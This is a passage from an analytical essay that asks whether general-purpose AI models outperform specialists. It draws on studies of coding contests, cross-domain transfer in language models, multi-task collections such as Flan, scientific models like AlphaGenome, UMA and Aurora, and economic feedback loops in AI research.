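Specialisation worked at first. Further training on coding added 134 points, and the contest procedure added another 407. For the IOI, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem. Software grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups and chose up to 50 programs to submit. The system scored 213 out of 600 points, and a gold medal required about 360.

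OpenAI later gave o3 the same six problems. For each problem, o3 generated about 1,000 candidate solutions, and the researchers submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. It scored 395.64. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work, for instance by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its results with those of a faster one. This self-checking replaced much of the procedure that people had designed for o1-ioi.

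The general-purpose o3 beat the earlier specialist, o1-ioi, but according to OpenAI's paper, o3 was also trained with significantly more computation than o1. The natural comparison would be between o3 and an "o3-ioi", meaning o3 with the same extra coding practice that o1-ioi received. If o3-ioi scored higher than o3, specialisation would still be worthwhile at o3's level.

Computation at test time can also change the result. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IOI with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight general-purpose model. Their system generates many candidate programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks them and submits from different groups in turn, much as o1-ioi's did. Because this procedure was designed for contests, the result reflects the whole system and doesn't measure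 what the network learned from its varied training.

Mathematics followed a similar course. In 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One, AlphaProof, writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and the other specialises in geometry. A year later, general-purpose models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language. But they also benefited from another year's progress in training, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between o3 and o1-ioi.

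### Telling breadth from scale

In the MoEMB study, a large generalist beat smaller specialists but lost to specialists of its own size. The comparison between o1-ioi and o3 could follow the same pattern, and the one between BloombergGPT and GPT-4 probably does.

The practical conclusion from such comparisons is still sound, because a hospital or bank choosing between two finished models cares which one works better, whatever the reason. A specialised model built on last year's general-purpose model may be obsolete soon after its release. But a lead that comes from spending more on training will last only as long as the spending gap. To find out whether breadth itself helps, researchers have to start from the same model and vary only the data.

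Shi, Su and colleagues (2023) came closer to this in *Specialist or Generalist?*. They fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's pretrained language model, on 2,000 to 10,000 examples of a target task. They first trained some copies on about 52,000 general instructions with answers written by GPT-4. The table gives accuracy when the target was a broad mixture of classification tasks.

| Size of model | Task-specific examples | Without general data | With general data | Gain |
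|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2,000 | 65.36% | 71.31% | 5.95 |
| 7 billion parameters | 10,000 | 80.02% | 80.17% | 0.15 |
| 13 billion parameters | 2,000 | 70.59% | 73.13% | 2.54 |
| 13 billion parameters | 10,000 | 81.01% | 81.93% | 0.92 |

General data helped most when task-specific data was scarce, as one would expect from Tripuraneni and colleagues' bound. It made little difference on a narrower task, judging restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. On questions that required factual knowledge, the machine-written general data could even worsen performance, which Shi and colleagues attribute to false statements in the data.

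The gain at 10,000 examples may be larger than the table shows. In another experiment in the same paper, also with the smaller model and 10,000 classification examples, general data raised accuracy from 78.12% to 84.0%. The copies with general data also had more training in total, so some of the benefit could come from the extra training.

Training on general data alone worked less well than task-specific training. The smaller model scored 53.2% on classification after training only on the general instructions, compared with 80.0% for the specialist trained on 10,000 examples. The general data did raise accuracy by about 6 points on average on classification data sets that the researchers had kept out of training. Korniak and colleagues found the same pattern in their robot experiments.

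### Practice in one domain, results in another

Reinforcement learning allows a cleaner test, because researchers can give copies of one model the same amount of practice in different domains. In the usual method, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the better answers more likely. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 5,000 problems per domain. The table shows how many percentage points the model gained in each domain during training.

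| Practised on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Every kind of training helped in every domain, but the gains were very uneven. Training on logic improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, while training on mathematics barely helped with puzzles.

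Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, and that almost any practice at reasoning brings this knowledge out. That would explain the 24-point gain in mathematics from training on logic problems about truth-tellers and liars, which probably taught the model little algebra or geometry. On their account, the pretraining data contained fewer puzzles of the kind tested, so the model had to learn those by practising on puzzles. If they are right, the large gains in the first column depend mainly on what the model learned before reinforcement learning.

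Other studies also leave room for this explanation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that learns to predict how software will respond to an agent's actions. Reinforcement learning on command-line sessions alone improved its predictions by 14.2 points in that domain, 11.8 in web search, 11.5 in software engineering and 5.0 in calls to external tools. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes the gains in the other domains to general knowledge of how environments behave. But these gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which seems early for the model to have learned much that was new.

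The pattern of transfer also depends on the models and tests. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examines specialists in four domains, including mathematics and SQL, a language for querying databases. It reports mathematical guarantees about accuracy, which are more cautious than measured scores. When tested outside their training domains, the specialists improved on the original model in nine of 12 cases. Training on mathematics helped in every domain, but training on the other domains helped little or not at all in mathematics, the reverse of what Yang and colleagues found. SQL remained the most isolated domain.

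### When practice elsewhere does harm

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, tested whether coding practice improves a language model's reasoning in other areas. They trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 12,000 coding problems. One version had only been pretrained, and the other had also learned to follow instructions. The instruction-following version improved on four of five mathematics and puzzle tests, rising from 69% to 72% on a standard mathematics test. The pretrained-only version got worse on four of the five, falling from 56.4% to 50.8% on the same mathematics test.

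Li, Pan and colleagues found that rigid formats in the coding data affected how the pretrained-only model presented its answers, so the grading software sometimes couldn't extract them. The drop may therefore reflect poor formatting more than poor reasoning. Formatting could also explain some gains, because a model that learns to present its answers properly will score higher even if it reasons no better.

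Mathematics practice had similarly confusing effects on programming. After practising on one collection of mathematics problems, the pretrained-only version rose from 70% to 82% on one coding test and fell from 65% to 39% on another. A real change in programming ability would be unlikely to raise one score and lower the other. These experiments are some evidence that code practice can help with other reasoning, but they don't test how much a model benefits from having code in its pretraining data.

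The order of training also matters. Yang and colleagues' model scored 38.3% on science questions after training only on science. Training on mathematics and then science raised the score to 40.8%, but the reverse order lowered it to 25.4%. Training on one subject after another can therefore leave a model worse at the earlier subject than a specialist.

Mixing the subjects avoided most of this damage. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored 2.3 points below the mathematics specialist, 1.7 above the science specialist and 7.2 above the logic specialist. The lead in logic is doubtful, since a model trained on logic alone reached 97.7% in the paper's training records, higher than the mixed model's 95.4%. The other two differences are small and in opposite directions, so the mixed model is close to parity with the specialists.

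Most of these studies train models on problems with answers that a program can check. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares this with training on open-ended conversation, where a second model trained on human preferences scores the replies. Both approaches used the same number of training prompts and the same optimisation method. Training on conversation brought large gains in reasoning and coding as well as in conversation, whereas training on checkable problems improved conversation much less. How broadly a model improves may therefore depend on the kind of feedback it gets as well as the subjects it trains on.

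The training method can also matter. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Huan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's ability to generalise than imitation of example answers did. A specialist trained by reinforcement learning might therefore keep more of its original breadth, which would reduce a generalist's advantage outside the specialist's field.

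### From ten tasks to 1,836

These experiments cover only a few domains. Researchers have also trained language models on dozens to thousands of tasks to test whether the benefit grows with task diversity.

In *Muppet*, Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues (2021) added a stage of multi-task training between pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained copies of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on collections of 10 to 40 data sets, each containing the smaller ones, and another copy on all 46. They then fine-tuned every copy on the same five tasks. For most of these tasks, multi-task training on fewer than about 15 data sets made the final model worse than fine-tuning RoBERTa directly. Beyond a critical point of between 10 and 25 data sets, depending on the task, performance rose roughly linearly with the number of data sets.

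This result may explain some earlier failures of multi-task training, which used about a dozen data sets. A study that stops at 10 tasks might show only harm and miss a benefit that appears at 30. But larger collections of data sets also contained more examples, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

The benefit was largest for tasks with little data of their own. The full multi-task stage raised accuracy from 78.7% to 87.8% on a small test of whether one sentence implies another, but left it at 91.9% on a large test of whether two questions mean the same thing. The method also lowered some scores. Another model, BART, fell from 84.1% to 75.9% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

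Aghajanyan and colleagues also came close to measuring *c*(*n*), the resources needed to learn another task. They took two tasks left out of the multi-task stage and fine-tuned each copy of RoBERTa on between 10% and 100% of their data. Copies already trained on 34 or more data sets reached high accuracy with much less data than plain RoBERTa needed. This is evidence that breadth can reduce the data needed for a new task, but an experiment with two new tasks and a few dozen training tasks is too small to show whether the reduction keeps growing.

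Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) extended the range much further in *The Flan Collection*. They studied the data and methods behind Google's 2022 Flan models, which were trained on written instructions for 1,836 tasks. They fine-tuned models of five sizes on random selections ranging from 8 tasks to the full collection. Every selection included the same eight tasks, so the researchers could see how performance on those tasks changed as others were added.

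On the tasks seen in training, performance peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined. Larger models peaked later and declined less, which fits the evidence that extra capacity reduces interference. On an exam covering 57 subjects outside the training collection, every model except the smallest kept improving up to the full 1,836 tasks. An earlier Google study, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), also found that adding groups of training tasks improved performance on unseen tasks, but only in sufficiently large models.

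Scores on the held-out exam rose log-linearly with the number of tasks, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Going from 8 tasks to 16 helped about as much as going from 918 to 1,836, which means each additional task contributed less as the total grew. Longpre and colleagues warn that going beyond 1,800 tasks may not help without attention to their quality and diversity.

One of their experiments supports the idea that task variety is valuable in itself. They created new tasks from existing data by reversing some of the original tasks, such as giving the model an answer and having it write the question. Without these reversed tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model's score on the held-out exam fell from 50.3 to 41.7, while its average on the familiar tasks stayed at 73.8.

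Flan's training on many tasks also gave developers of specialised models a better starting point. When the researchers fine-tuned models on a single task, those that had already been through Flan training learned faster and reached higher accuracy than those that hadn't.

### Buying breadth one domain at a time

The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng doubts that general-purpose models acquire new abilities as easily as their name suggests. He made this argument in a December letter, *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, in the newsletter The Batch (2025). Ng accepts that training on the public web made language models far more general than earlier systems. But he argues that labs have now used nearly all of the open web, and that further progress is piecemeal. To improve a model's knowledge of a niche in finance or healthcare, researchers have to find or generate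 data for that niche and clean it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may have to build many simulated environments for it to practise in.

More than 35 companies now sell reinforcement learning environments, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Some hire developers to copy the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats for agents to practise on. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds for ChatGPT Agent.

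If Ng is right, a general-purpose model's range depends largely on how many domains its developer has paid for. The developer can still build a large lead by outspending its rivals. But if the hundredth website costs as much to copy as the first, and agents need as much practice on it, *c*(*n*) isn't falling and the advantage doesn't compound. A company that wants a specialist model for one domain can also buy only the environments it needs.

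Yang and colleagues' results partly support Ng. Logic and puzzles needed their own practice data, and in every domain the model gained most from practising that domain. But practice in any domain improved mathematics, and the conversation experiments also showed gains in coding and reasoning. Ng allows for some generalisation of this kind. His argument depends on how often practice in one purchased environment reduces the need for the next. Researchers could measure this by training an agent on ten copied websites, then on 100, and counting how many attempts it needs to master a new one.

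### What happens to the specialised versions?

Labs still release specialised versions of their general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex for programming and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber for computer security. This suggests that they see some value in specialisation, though not necessarily better performance. A lab might also want a version it can price separately or offer only to certain customers.

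Developers could merge a specialised version into the main model by combining the weights, training the main model to imitate it or reusing its training data. SEAgent's merged model learned by imitating five software specialists and narrowly outscored them. o3 succeeded without needing o1-ioi's contest procedure, but OpenAI describes o3's training only in general terms, so this success doesn't show that o3 inherited anything from o1-ioi.

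There is better evidence that labs reuse data. SemiAnalysis reports that they keep practice environments for future models and use records of earlier practice sessions in later training. Work done for one product can therefore improve the next general-purpose model, even if the specialised version is discontinued.

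## Do scientific prediction models gain from learning many kinds of data at once?

Scientific prediction allows cleaner comparisons between generalist and specialist models than language modeling does. Researchers can check predictions against laboratory measurements or physics calculations, and they have spent years building strong models for single problems. In this section, a generalist covers several kinds of measurement or several branches of a science, and a specialist covers one.

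### One network for thousands of genomic signals

More than 98% of the genetic variation observed in humans lies outside the DNA that codes for proteins. A mutation there can still cause disease by changing how active a gene is or how the cell processes its RNA, the working copy of the gene. Laboratories measure these effects with many techniques, and researchers have built specialist models to predict several of the effects. SpliceAI and Pangolin, for example, predict *splicing*, in which the cell cuts some segments out of the RNA and joins the rest.

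*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva et al., 2026) describes a Google DeepMind network that predicts 11 kinds of signal at once from a stretch of human or mouse DNA a million letters long. Each output, called a *track*, predicts what one experiment would measure along that stretch, usually in one type of cell or tissue. AlphaGenome produces 5,930 tracks for human DNA and 1,128 for mouse DNA. They cover gene activity, splicing, how accessible the DNA is to proteins, which proteins bind to it, and which distant parts touch when it folds. To judge a mutation's effect, researchers run the network on the DNA with and without the mutation and compare the predictions.

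The variety in AlphaGenome's training data is in the outputs it learns to predict. Adam Kosiorek, one of its developers, noted in a conference keynote that it learned from just two examples, the human and mouse reference genomes. Nearly every output track is a linear transformation of the same internal representation. This is close to the setting in Tripuraneni and colleagues' theory, so training on varied data is more likely to help here than in Gato's mixture of games and captions.

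There are also biological reasons to expect that learning one signal helps a model predict another. In one type of leukaemia, a mutation near the gene TAL1 creates a binding site for a protein called MYB. AlphaGenome predicts that the mutation makes the DNA there more accessible and makes TAL1, 7,500 letters away, more active. A network that has learned to recognise such binding sites from accessibility data can use them to predict gene activity.

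AlphaGenome beat the best outside model on 22 of 24 tests of track prediction in parts of the genome kept out of training. It matched or beat the best outside model on 25 of 26 tests of predicting the effects of mutations, up from 24 in the preprint, *AlphaGenome* (2025). Some of these outside models, such as Borzoi, were also generalists. Compared with specialist models, AlphaGenome beat Orca by 6.3% at predicting how DNA folds and ProCapNet by 15% at predicting where cells start copying genes. It beat ChromBPNet at predicting DNA accessibility by 1.6% for one type of experiment and 9.5% for another.

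The splicing tests were closer. In the table, 1 would mean that a model separated harmful variants from harmless ones perfectly.

| Splicing test | AlphaGenome | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Disease variants away from splice sites | 0.66 | 0.64 (Pangolin) |
| Disease variants at or near splice sites | 0.57 | 0.55 (Pangolin) |
| Disease variants that change a protein | 0.18 | 0.16 (DeltaSplice and Pangolin) |
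| Rare variants tested in a laboratory assay | 0.51 | 0.54 (Pangolin) |

### How much of AlphaGenome's lead comes from breadth?

Besides learning more signals than these specialists, AlphaGenome reads longer stretches of DNA. SpliceAI and ProCapNet read about 10,000 letters or fewer. Versions of AlphaGenome that Avsec and colleagues trained on sequences of 32,000 letters or fewer did worse than versions trained on sequences of a million. The version that predicts the effects of mutations also learned to reproduce the combined predictions of several earlier copies of the model, which improved its accuracy. Developers of a specialist could use longer sequences and this training method too.

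In a better test, Avsec and colleagues kept AlphaGenome's design but trained networks in which only one group of signals, such as splicing or gene activity, could change the shared layers. The full network generally did better than these restricted ones. Since the networks had the same design and read the same DNA, this is good evidence of positive transfer, although the settings may have suited the full network better.

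The benefit of training on many kinds of data depended on the task. A network trained only on accessibility data predicted well how mutations change accessibility, while predictions of changes in gene activity improved with training on the full set of signals. Leaving out any single group of signals usually reduced performance only slightly, which suggests that the signals contain overlapping information.

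Some of the practical value of breadth doesn't depend on transfer. Avsec and colleagues trained a small additional model to pick out the mutations that really change gene activity. This model used AlphaGenome's predictions for several kinds of signal and scored 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. AlphaGenome alone had scored 0.68, and the best earlier result was 0.71. Combining several kinds of prediction worked better than using only those for gene activity, but a collection of specialist models could also supply them.

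AlphaGenome also came within 1% of a specialist model's performance on a task that only the specialist had trained for, linking stretches of regulatory DNA to the genes they control. Adding AlphaGenome's predictions to the specialist's inputs gave the best result, so the specialist benefited from the generalist's broader training.

### One model for molecules, materials and catalysts

Meta's Universal Models for Atoms (UMA) predict the same few quantities for varied inputs. In *UMA*, Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025) give the network the position and element of every atom in a structure, along with the structure's total electric charge and spin, and the network predicts the structure's energy. The way the energy changes as an atom moves gives the force on that atom. A simulation uses these forces to move all the atoms a tiny step, sometimes repeating this millions of times.

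The training answers come from density functional theory (DFT), a standard method for approximating the behaviour of electrons. DFT's computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so a structure twice as large takes eight times as long. A network like UMA takes only about twice as long. Of the 459 million training structures, about 229 million come from catalysis, 101 million are inorganic materials, 76 million are molecules, 29 million are metal–organic frameworks (porous materials that can capture carbon dioxide) and 25 million are molecular crystals.

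Each field uses its own version of DFT, so the same atoms can have different energies in two data sets. UMA therefore takes an extra input that specifies which version its predictions should match. Wood and colleagues also adjust the energies so that all five data sets have similar ranges, much as PopArt rescales the scores of different Atari games.

UMA's small and medium models use a *mixture of linear experts*. ScaleZero's router sends each piece of input to one of eight experts, but UMA blends all its experts. Suppose a layer has two experts, one that multiplies its input by 2 and one that multiplies it by 6. If the router gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the layer multiplies its input by 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. The computer can calculate the 3 once and then use it without running the separate experts. UMA's experts are large tables of numbers, which it blends in the same way.

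The router uses only information that stays fixed during a simulation, such as the elements present and the version of DFT, so UMA blends its weights once, before the simulation starts. The medium model, UMA-M, has 1.4 billion parameters but runs as a network of about 50 million. In effect, UMA builds a custom network for each chemical system from shared weights, so it resembles a set of specialists more than its name suggests.

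### Joint training at two sizes

Wood and colleagues compared joint training with single-field training at two model sizes. For the small model, UMA-S, which has about 6 million active parameters, joint training without experts always did worse than single-field training. With 32 experts, the joint model roughly matched the small single-field models. Increasing the number of experts from one to eight improved the joint model substantially, increasing it to 32 helped less, and increasing it to 128 made almost no difference.

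As in MoEMB, extra capacity removed most of the penalty for sharing. But UMA-S stores 150 million parameters, while all five specialists together have only 30 million if each has 6 million.

Joint training did better with the large model, UMA-L, which has 700 million parameters and no experts. In most cases, its errors were lower than those of specialists of the same design and size. The exception was predicting forces in molecules, where both had small errors. The large specialists often overfitted, especially on forces, but the joint model did not.

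Joint training made a very large network worth using, but the specialists it beat were probably too large for their data. As with Kim's Atari world models, a smaller specialist could probably have avoided the problem. eSEN, a materials specialist with only 30 million parameters, has lower errors on new materials than UMA-M.

### UMA against published specialists

The table compares UMA-M with the best specialist model that Wood and colleagues list for each field. Energy errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV), and force errors are in meV per ångström.

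| Field and quantity | UMA-M's average error | Best specialist's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Inorganic materials, energy per atom | 18.2 | 14.9 |
| Inorganic materials, forces | 50.7 | 46.3 |
| Catalysts, adsorption energy | 45.5 | 306.5 |
| Catalysts, forces | 20.2 | 15.7 |
| Molecules, forces | 5.44 | 7.39 |
| Molecular crystals, energy per atom | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| Molecular crystals, forces | 2.83 | 5.39 |
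| Metal–organic frameworks, adsorption energy | 294.1 | 316.0 |
| Metal–organic frameworks, forces | 10.3 | 7.2 |

UMA-M does better in five rows and the specialists do better in four. The huge gap in adsorption energy, the energy change when a molecule attaches to a surface, is probably due in large part to a change of method that a specialist could also adopt. The older catalyst models predict this quantity directly, while UMA predicts the total energy with and without the attached molecule and subtracts. Wood and colleagues say this may account better for changes in the surface itself.

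UMA-M leads on molecules and crystals partly because of its size, since the specialist models for both are small. UMA-S is a fairer comparison. An early version had an average force error of 8.64 on molecules, worse than the specialist's 7.39, and 5.04 on crystals, slightly better than the specialist's 5.39.

Wood and colleagues report that UMA performs similarly to or better than specialised models without fine-tuning. Their table generally supports this, but one of their best-known results came after fine-tuning. For Matbench Discovery, a popular test of whether a model can identify stable materials, the researchers fine-tuned UMA on data that matched the benchmark's version of DFT. UMA-M then scored 0.929, compared with 0.925 for a version of eSEN. In a practical catalyst test without fine-tuning, UMA-M found the most stable arrangement of a molecule on a surface 72% of the time, compared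 with 61% for the best listed specialist.

Most of these scores measure agreement with DFT, which is an approximation. *UniFFBench* (2025) tests universal models of this type against laboratory measurements and checks how reliably their simulations finish. The models' raw speeds differed fourfold, but their practical efficiency differed more than 53-fold once failed simulations were counted. A model's average error on single structures is therefore a poor guide to whether it can complete a long simulation.

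### Aurora's weather data

Aurora, a Microsoft weather model with 1.3 billion parameters, learns from different sources of atmospheric data. According to *A foundation model for the Earth system* (2025), published in *Nature*, it trained on more than a million hours of data, mostly from weather and climate simulations. It takes recent states of the atmosphere, predicts the state a fixed interval later, and feeds that prediction back in to forecast further ahead. Developers fine-tune the trained model for specific purposes.

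Aurora's developers found that a large model forecast the atmosphere better after training on several data sets than after training on one. They presented this as the first demonstration of its kind, and Microsoft's *Introducing Aurora* lists the value of diverse pretraining data as a key finding. The result supports positive transfer between sources, but it doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. It is therefore weaker evidence for variety itself than AlphaGenome's experiments, in which every network took the same DNA as input.

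Aurora also learned to forecast air pollution five days ahead. Microsoft reports that it outperformed the leading physics-based simulations of atmospheric chemistry on 74% of targets. This result doesn't show how much the earlier weather data contributed. Measuring that would require comparing Aurora with a network of the same design trained only on pollution data.

*Xaurora*, a follow-up from October 2026, makes a more modest claim about Aurora's performance, describing it as "competitive with" the best operational forecasts and deep-learning models. It also compares Aurora's three public versions and finds that the one fine-tuned for operational weather forecasting is the most accurate, so specialisation still improved accuracy after broad pretraining. *Xaurora* converts Aurora into a generative model, which can produce many possible forecasts instead of one. The new parameters start at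 values that leave Aurora's behaviour unchanged, so training begins with everything Aurora has already learned.

### Adding one kind of data at a time

Avsec and colleagues' tests of AlphaGenome come closest to measuring how the benefit changes with the number of kinds of data. They added groups of signals to the training one after another. Predictions of each signal track improved most when they added the matching kind of data. Predictions about mutations improved most when they first added gene activity and accessibility, and each later addition helped less.

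So the curve rises and then begins to level off. Its exact shape depends on the order in which signals are added, because a late one may repeat what the network has already learned from earlier ones. AlphaGenome was not trained on measured effects of mutations, so the mutation tests resemble held-out tasks. Flan's gains on its held-out exam diminished similarly.

The UMA experiments compare training on one field with training on five, but don't test two, three or four. Wood and colleagues also plot error against computation, parameters and the amount of data, and error falls in a regular way within the range they tested. Those plots use the full mixture of fields, so they can't show whether adding the fifth field helped less than adding the second.

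UMA-S-1.2, released in March 2026, was trained on additional data, including structures where solids meet liquids. It improved on the previous small model in most tests. For example, its energy error on inorganic materials fell from 20.2 to 17.4, though the best specialist's was still lower, at 14.9. On a set of unusual alloys, it overtook the best specialist, with an error of 17.2 compared with 20.0. But its force error on metal–organic frameworks rose from 13.3 to 15.5, and its error in the binding energy of molecular crystals rose from 2.13 to 3.02 kilojoules per mole.

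The new version also has twice as many experts and a separate output layer for each task, which the original avoided. The researchers doubled the weight of molecular data in training relative to both metal–organic frameworks and molecular crystals, so the losses in those two fields may come more from the balance of the training data than from the number of fields it covers.

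## Could a generalist's lead feed on itself?

A generalist's total saving over specialists can keep growing even if each added task helps less than the last, because all its tasks share one large initial cost. This growth is easy to mistake for a compounding advantage.

### Sharing a cost is not compounding

Suppose a generalist costs 1,000 units to train and 5 more to adapt to each task, while a specialist costs 20 per task.

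| Tasks | Generalist | Specialists | Generalist's total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,050 | 200 | −850 |
| 67 | 1,335 | 1,340 | 5 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 20,000 | 14,000 |

The generalist uses fewer units in total than the task-specific models from the 67th task on, and its total saving grows without limit. But each added task saves the same 15 units. The generalist's average falls towards 5 units per task, so the ratio of the task-specific total to the generalist's approaches four to one. Korniak and colleagues measured their 2.9-fold saving in training steps at only one number of tasks, so it could come from a fixed saving per task like this one.

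The generalist's advantage compounds only if the 5 units it needs for each new task fall as it learns more tasks. Suppose each new task takes 500 units divided by the number of tasks already learned, which is 5 units at 100 tasks and 0.5 at 1,000. The saving per task then rises only from 15 units to 19.5, and it can never exceed the 20 units a specialist needs. The generalist's pace increases more, since the same number of units covers ten times as many new tasks when it has learned 1,000 as when it has learned 100.

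For the lead to feed on itself, the cost of adding a task also has to fall because the model has learned earlier tasks. If a better training method halves every cost, the generalist costs 500 plus 2.5 per task and the specialist costs 10 per task, so the generalist still becomes cheaper at the 67th task. Generalist AI's falling data requirements may reflect this kind of general progress.

Developers also replace their base models regularly. If each new one requires another 1,000 units and has to be adapted again, the generalist must handle at least 67 tasks per generation to break even.

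### Specialists can inherit the gains

The specialist in this example starts from scratch. If its developer can fine-tune the generalist instead, the specialist also takes 5 units. When learning more tasks makes the generalist easier to adapt, it also makes the specialist easier to build, so even a compounding gain would not necessarily put the generalist ahead.

The generalist's owner can charge for access. At any price below 15 units per task, the specialist's developer saves money by starting from the generalist rather than from scratch. Competition between owners lowers the price, and freely available weights reduce it to zero. The owner of a generalist may therefore earn a great deal while specialists remain the best models for individual tasks. The earlier results are consistent with this. Flan training gave single-task models a better start, Aurora's most accurate public version was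 the one fine-tuned for operational forecasts, and the single-task robot experts that slightly beat Korniak and colleagues' multi-task networks had all started from π0.5.

A developer without access to the generalist's weights can train a smaller network on its answers in one domain. The smaller network is still subject to the imitation ceiling, but it may be much cheaper to run. A company that translates millions of product descriptions has little use for a model that can also write software. The generalist's owner can limit how many answers a customer collects, but can't sell the product without providing answers.

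Inheritance works less well for jobs that need many abilities at once. An assistant might have to read a contract, check the arithmetic and negotiate a change by email. Fine-tuning it heavily on contracts could damage its other skills, as training on games made SIMA 2 worse at mathematics, so the generalist could keep a lead on such jobs.

### Why a growing lead would be hard to see

Many benchmarks have a ceiling, which can hide a generalist's growing lead. Suppose a specialist gets 2% of answers wrong, and a generalist's error falls from 2% to 0.5% as it learns more tasks. The generalist now makes a quarter as many mistakes, but on a test of 100 questions the expected difference is one or two answers, which chance could easily produce. A ceiling can also hide a generalist's deficit, which makes ScaleZero's three ties on text games hard to interpret.

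A second difficulty is that most studies add data whenever they add tasks. The exceptions, Kim's pairs of Atari games and Korniak and colleagues' two sets of eight tasks, cover far too few tasks to show compounding. None of the experiments described so far measures how much training the next task needs after ten, 100 and 1,000 tasks on the same total budget. The closest to a direct test is the robot critic trained on 64 tasks, which then learned new ones no faster than one trained from scratch.

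### Feedback through data

A lead could also grow in ways other than transfer. A capable system can collect more training data, earn money to buy more computation, or speed up the research behind its successor.

Drexler (2019) calculates in *Reframing Superintelligence* that if *N* self-driving cars share what they learn, they gather a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time, and each car bears 1/*N* of the training cost. Better driving could then sell more cars, which would gather data faster still. Branwen has described a similar arrangement for general models, in which millions of copies would do their ordinary work, send difficult examples to a central training site and receive updated weights within hours.

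Neither arrangement requires a generalist. A fleet that can only drive benefits just as much from pooling, and Branwen himself notes that copies of a narrow model can share updates too. DreamerV3's single-task agents also gathered all their own experience. Generality may help an agent get started where nobody has recorded demonstrations, as when SIMA 2 taught itself to play ASKA. A specialist trained on another game would probably play ASKA badly.

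Diminishing returns make this loop hard to sustain. If each doubling of the data cuts the error by 7%, as in the earlier power-law example, each cut needs twice as much new data as the last. The system must therefore collect data twice as fast after each cut to keep the next from taking longer. Data collection could speed up that much when a robot first becomes reliable enough to sell, since a small improvement might then bring in many customers. This is much less likely once most potential customers already have a robot.

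### Feedback through revenue

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model how these loops combine in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In the economic loop, better AI raises output, which pays for more chips and data, which improve the AI. Output can mean that of a whole economy or the revenue of one company. They consider the effect on individual companies already obvious.

But they note that AI companies fund their spending largely through outside investment. Investors' expectations can grow faster than revenue, and they can collapse. Physical and political limits matter too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

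Breadth helps earn money because a company can sell one general model to programmers, hospitals and banks. But the company can spend that income on specialist models, and a rival with a single very profitable product can buy just as many chips.

A company can also grow fast without widening its relative lead. Suppose one company earns twice as much as another and both triple their revenue every year by reinvesting it. The ratio stays at two to one. To widen its relative lead, the larger company must get a better return on each dollar than the smaller one.

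### Feedback through AI research

The third loop has received the most attention. AI systems help researchers find better training methods, which produce more capable AI systems, and these help researchers more. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would cause a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computers stay fixed.

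They measure progress by *algorithmic efficiency*. If it doubles, training a model of a given ability takes half the computation. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The calculation then has three parts:

1. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so in the long run 1% more effort yields about 1% more efficiency.
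2. A 1% gain in efficiency raises the capability score by about 0.065 points.
3. To sustain the acceleration, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least the original 1%. That works out at about 15% per point.

There is almost no data on how much each point adds. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported working four times as fast with Claude. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though the loops seem to be strengthening.

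That conclusion depends heavily on the first part of the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast efficiency grows but use only the threefold one. The table shows the results of their calculation with the other estimates, if research effort still triples each year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest models | 18% |
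| 3-fold | Pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All of training | 13% |
| 10-fold | All of training | 7% |

With the last estimate, a 9% gain would exceed the threshold. But the fourfold speed-up is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. In a separate survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point, below every threshold in the table. Research also needs computation for experiments, so people's own tasks are only part of it.

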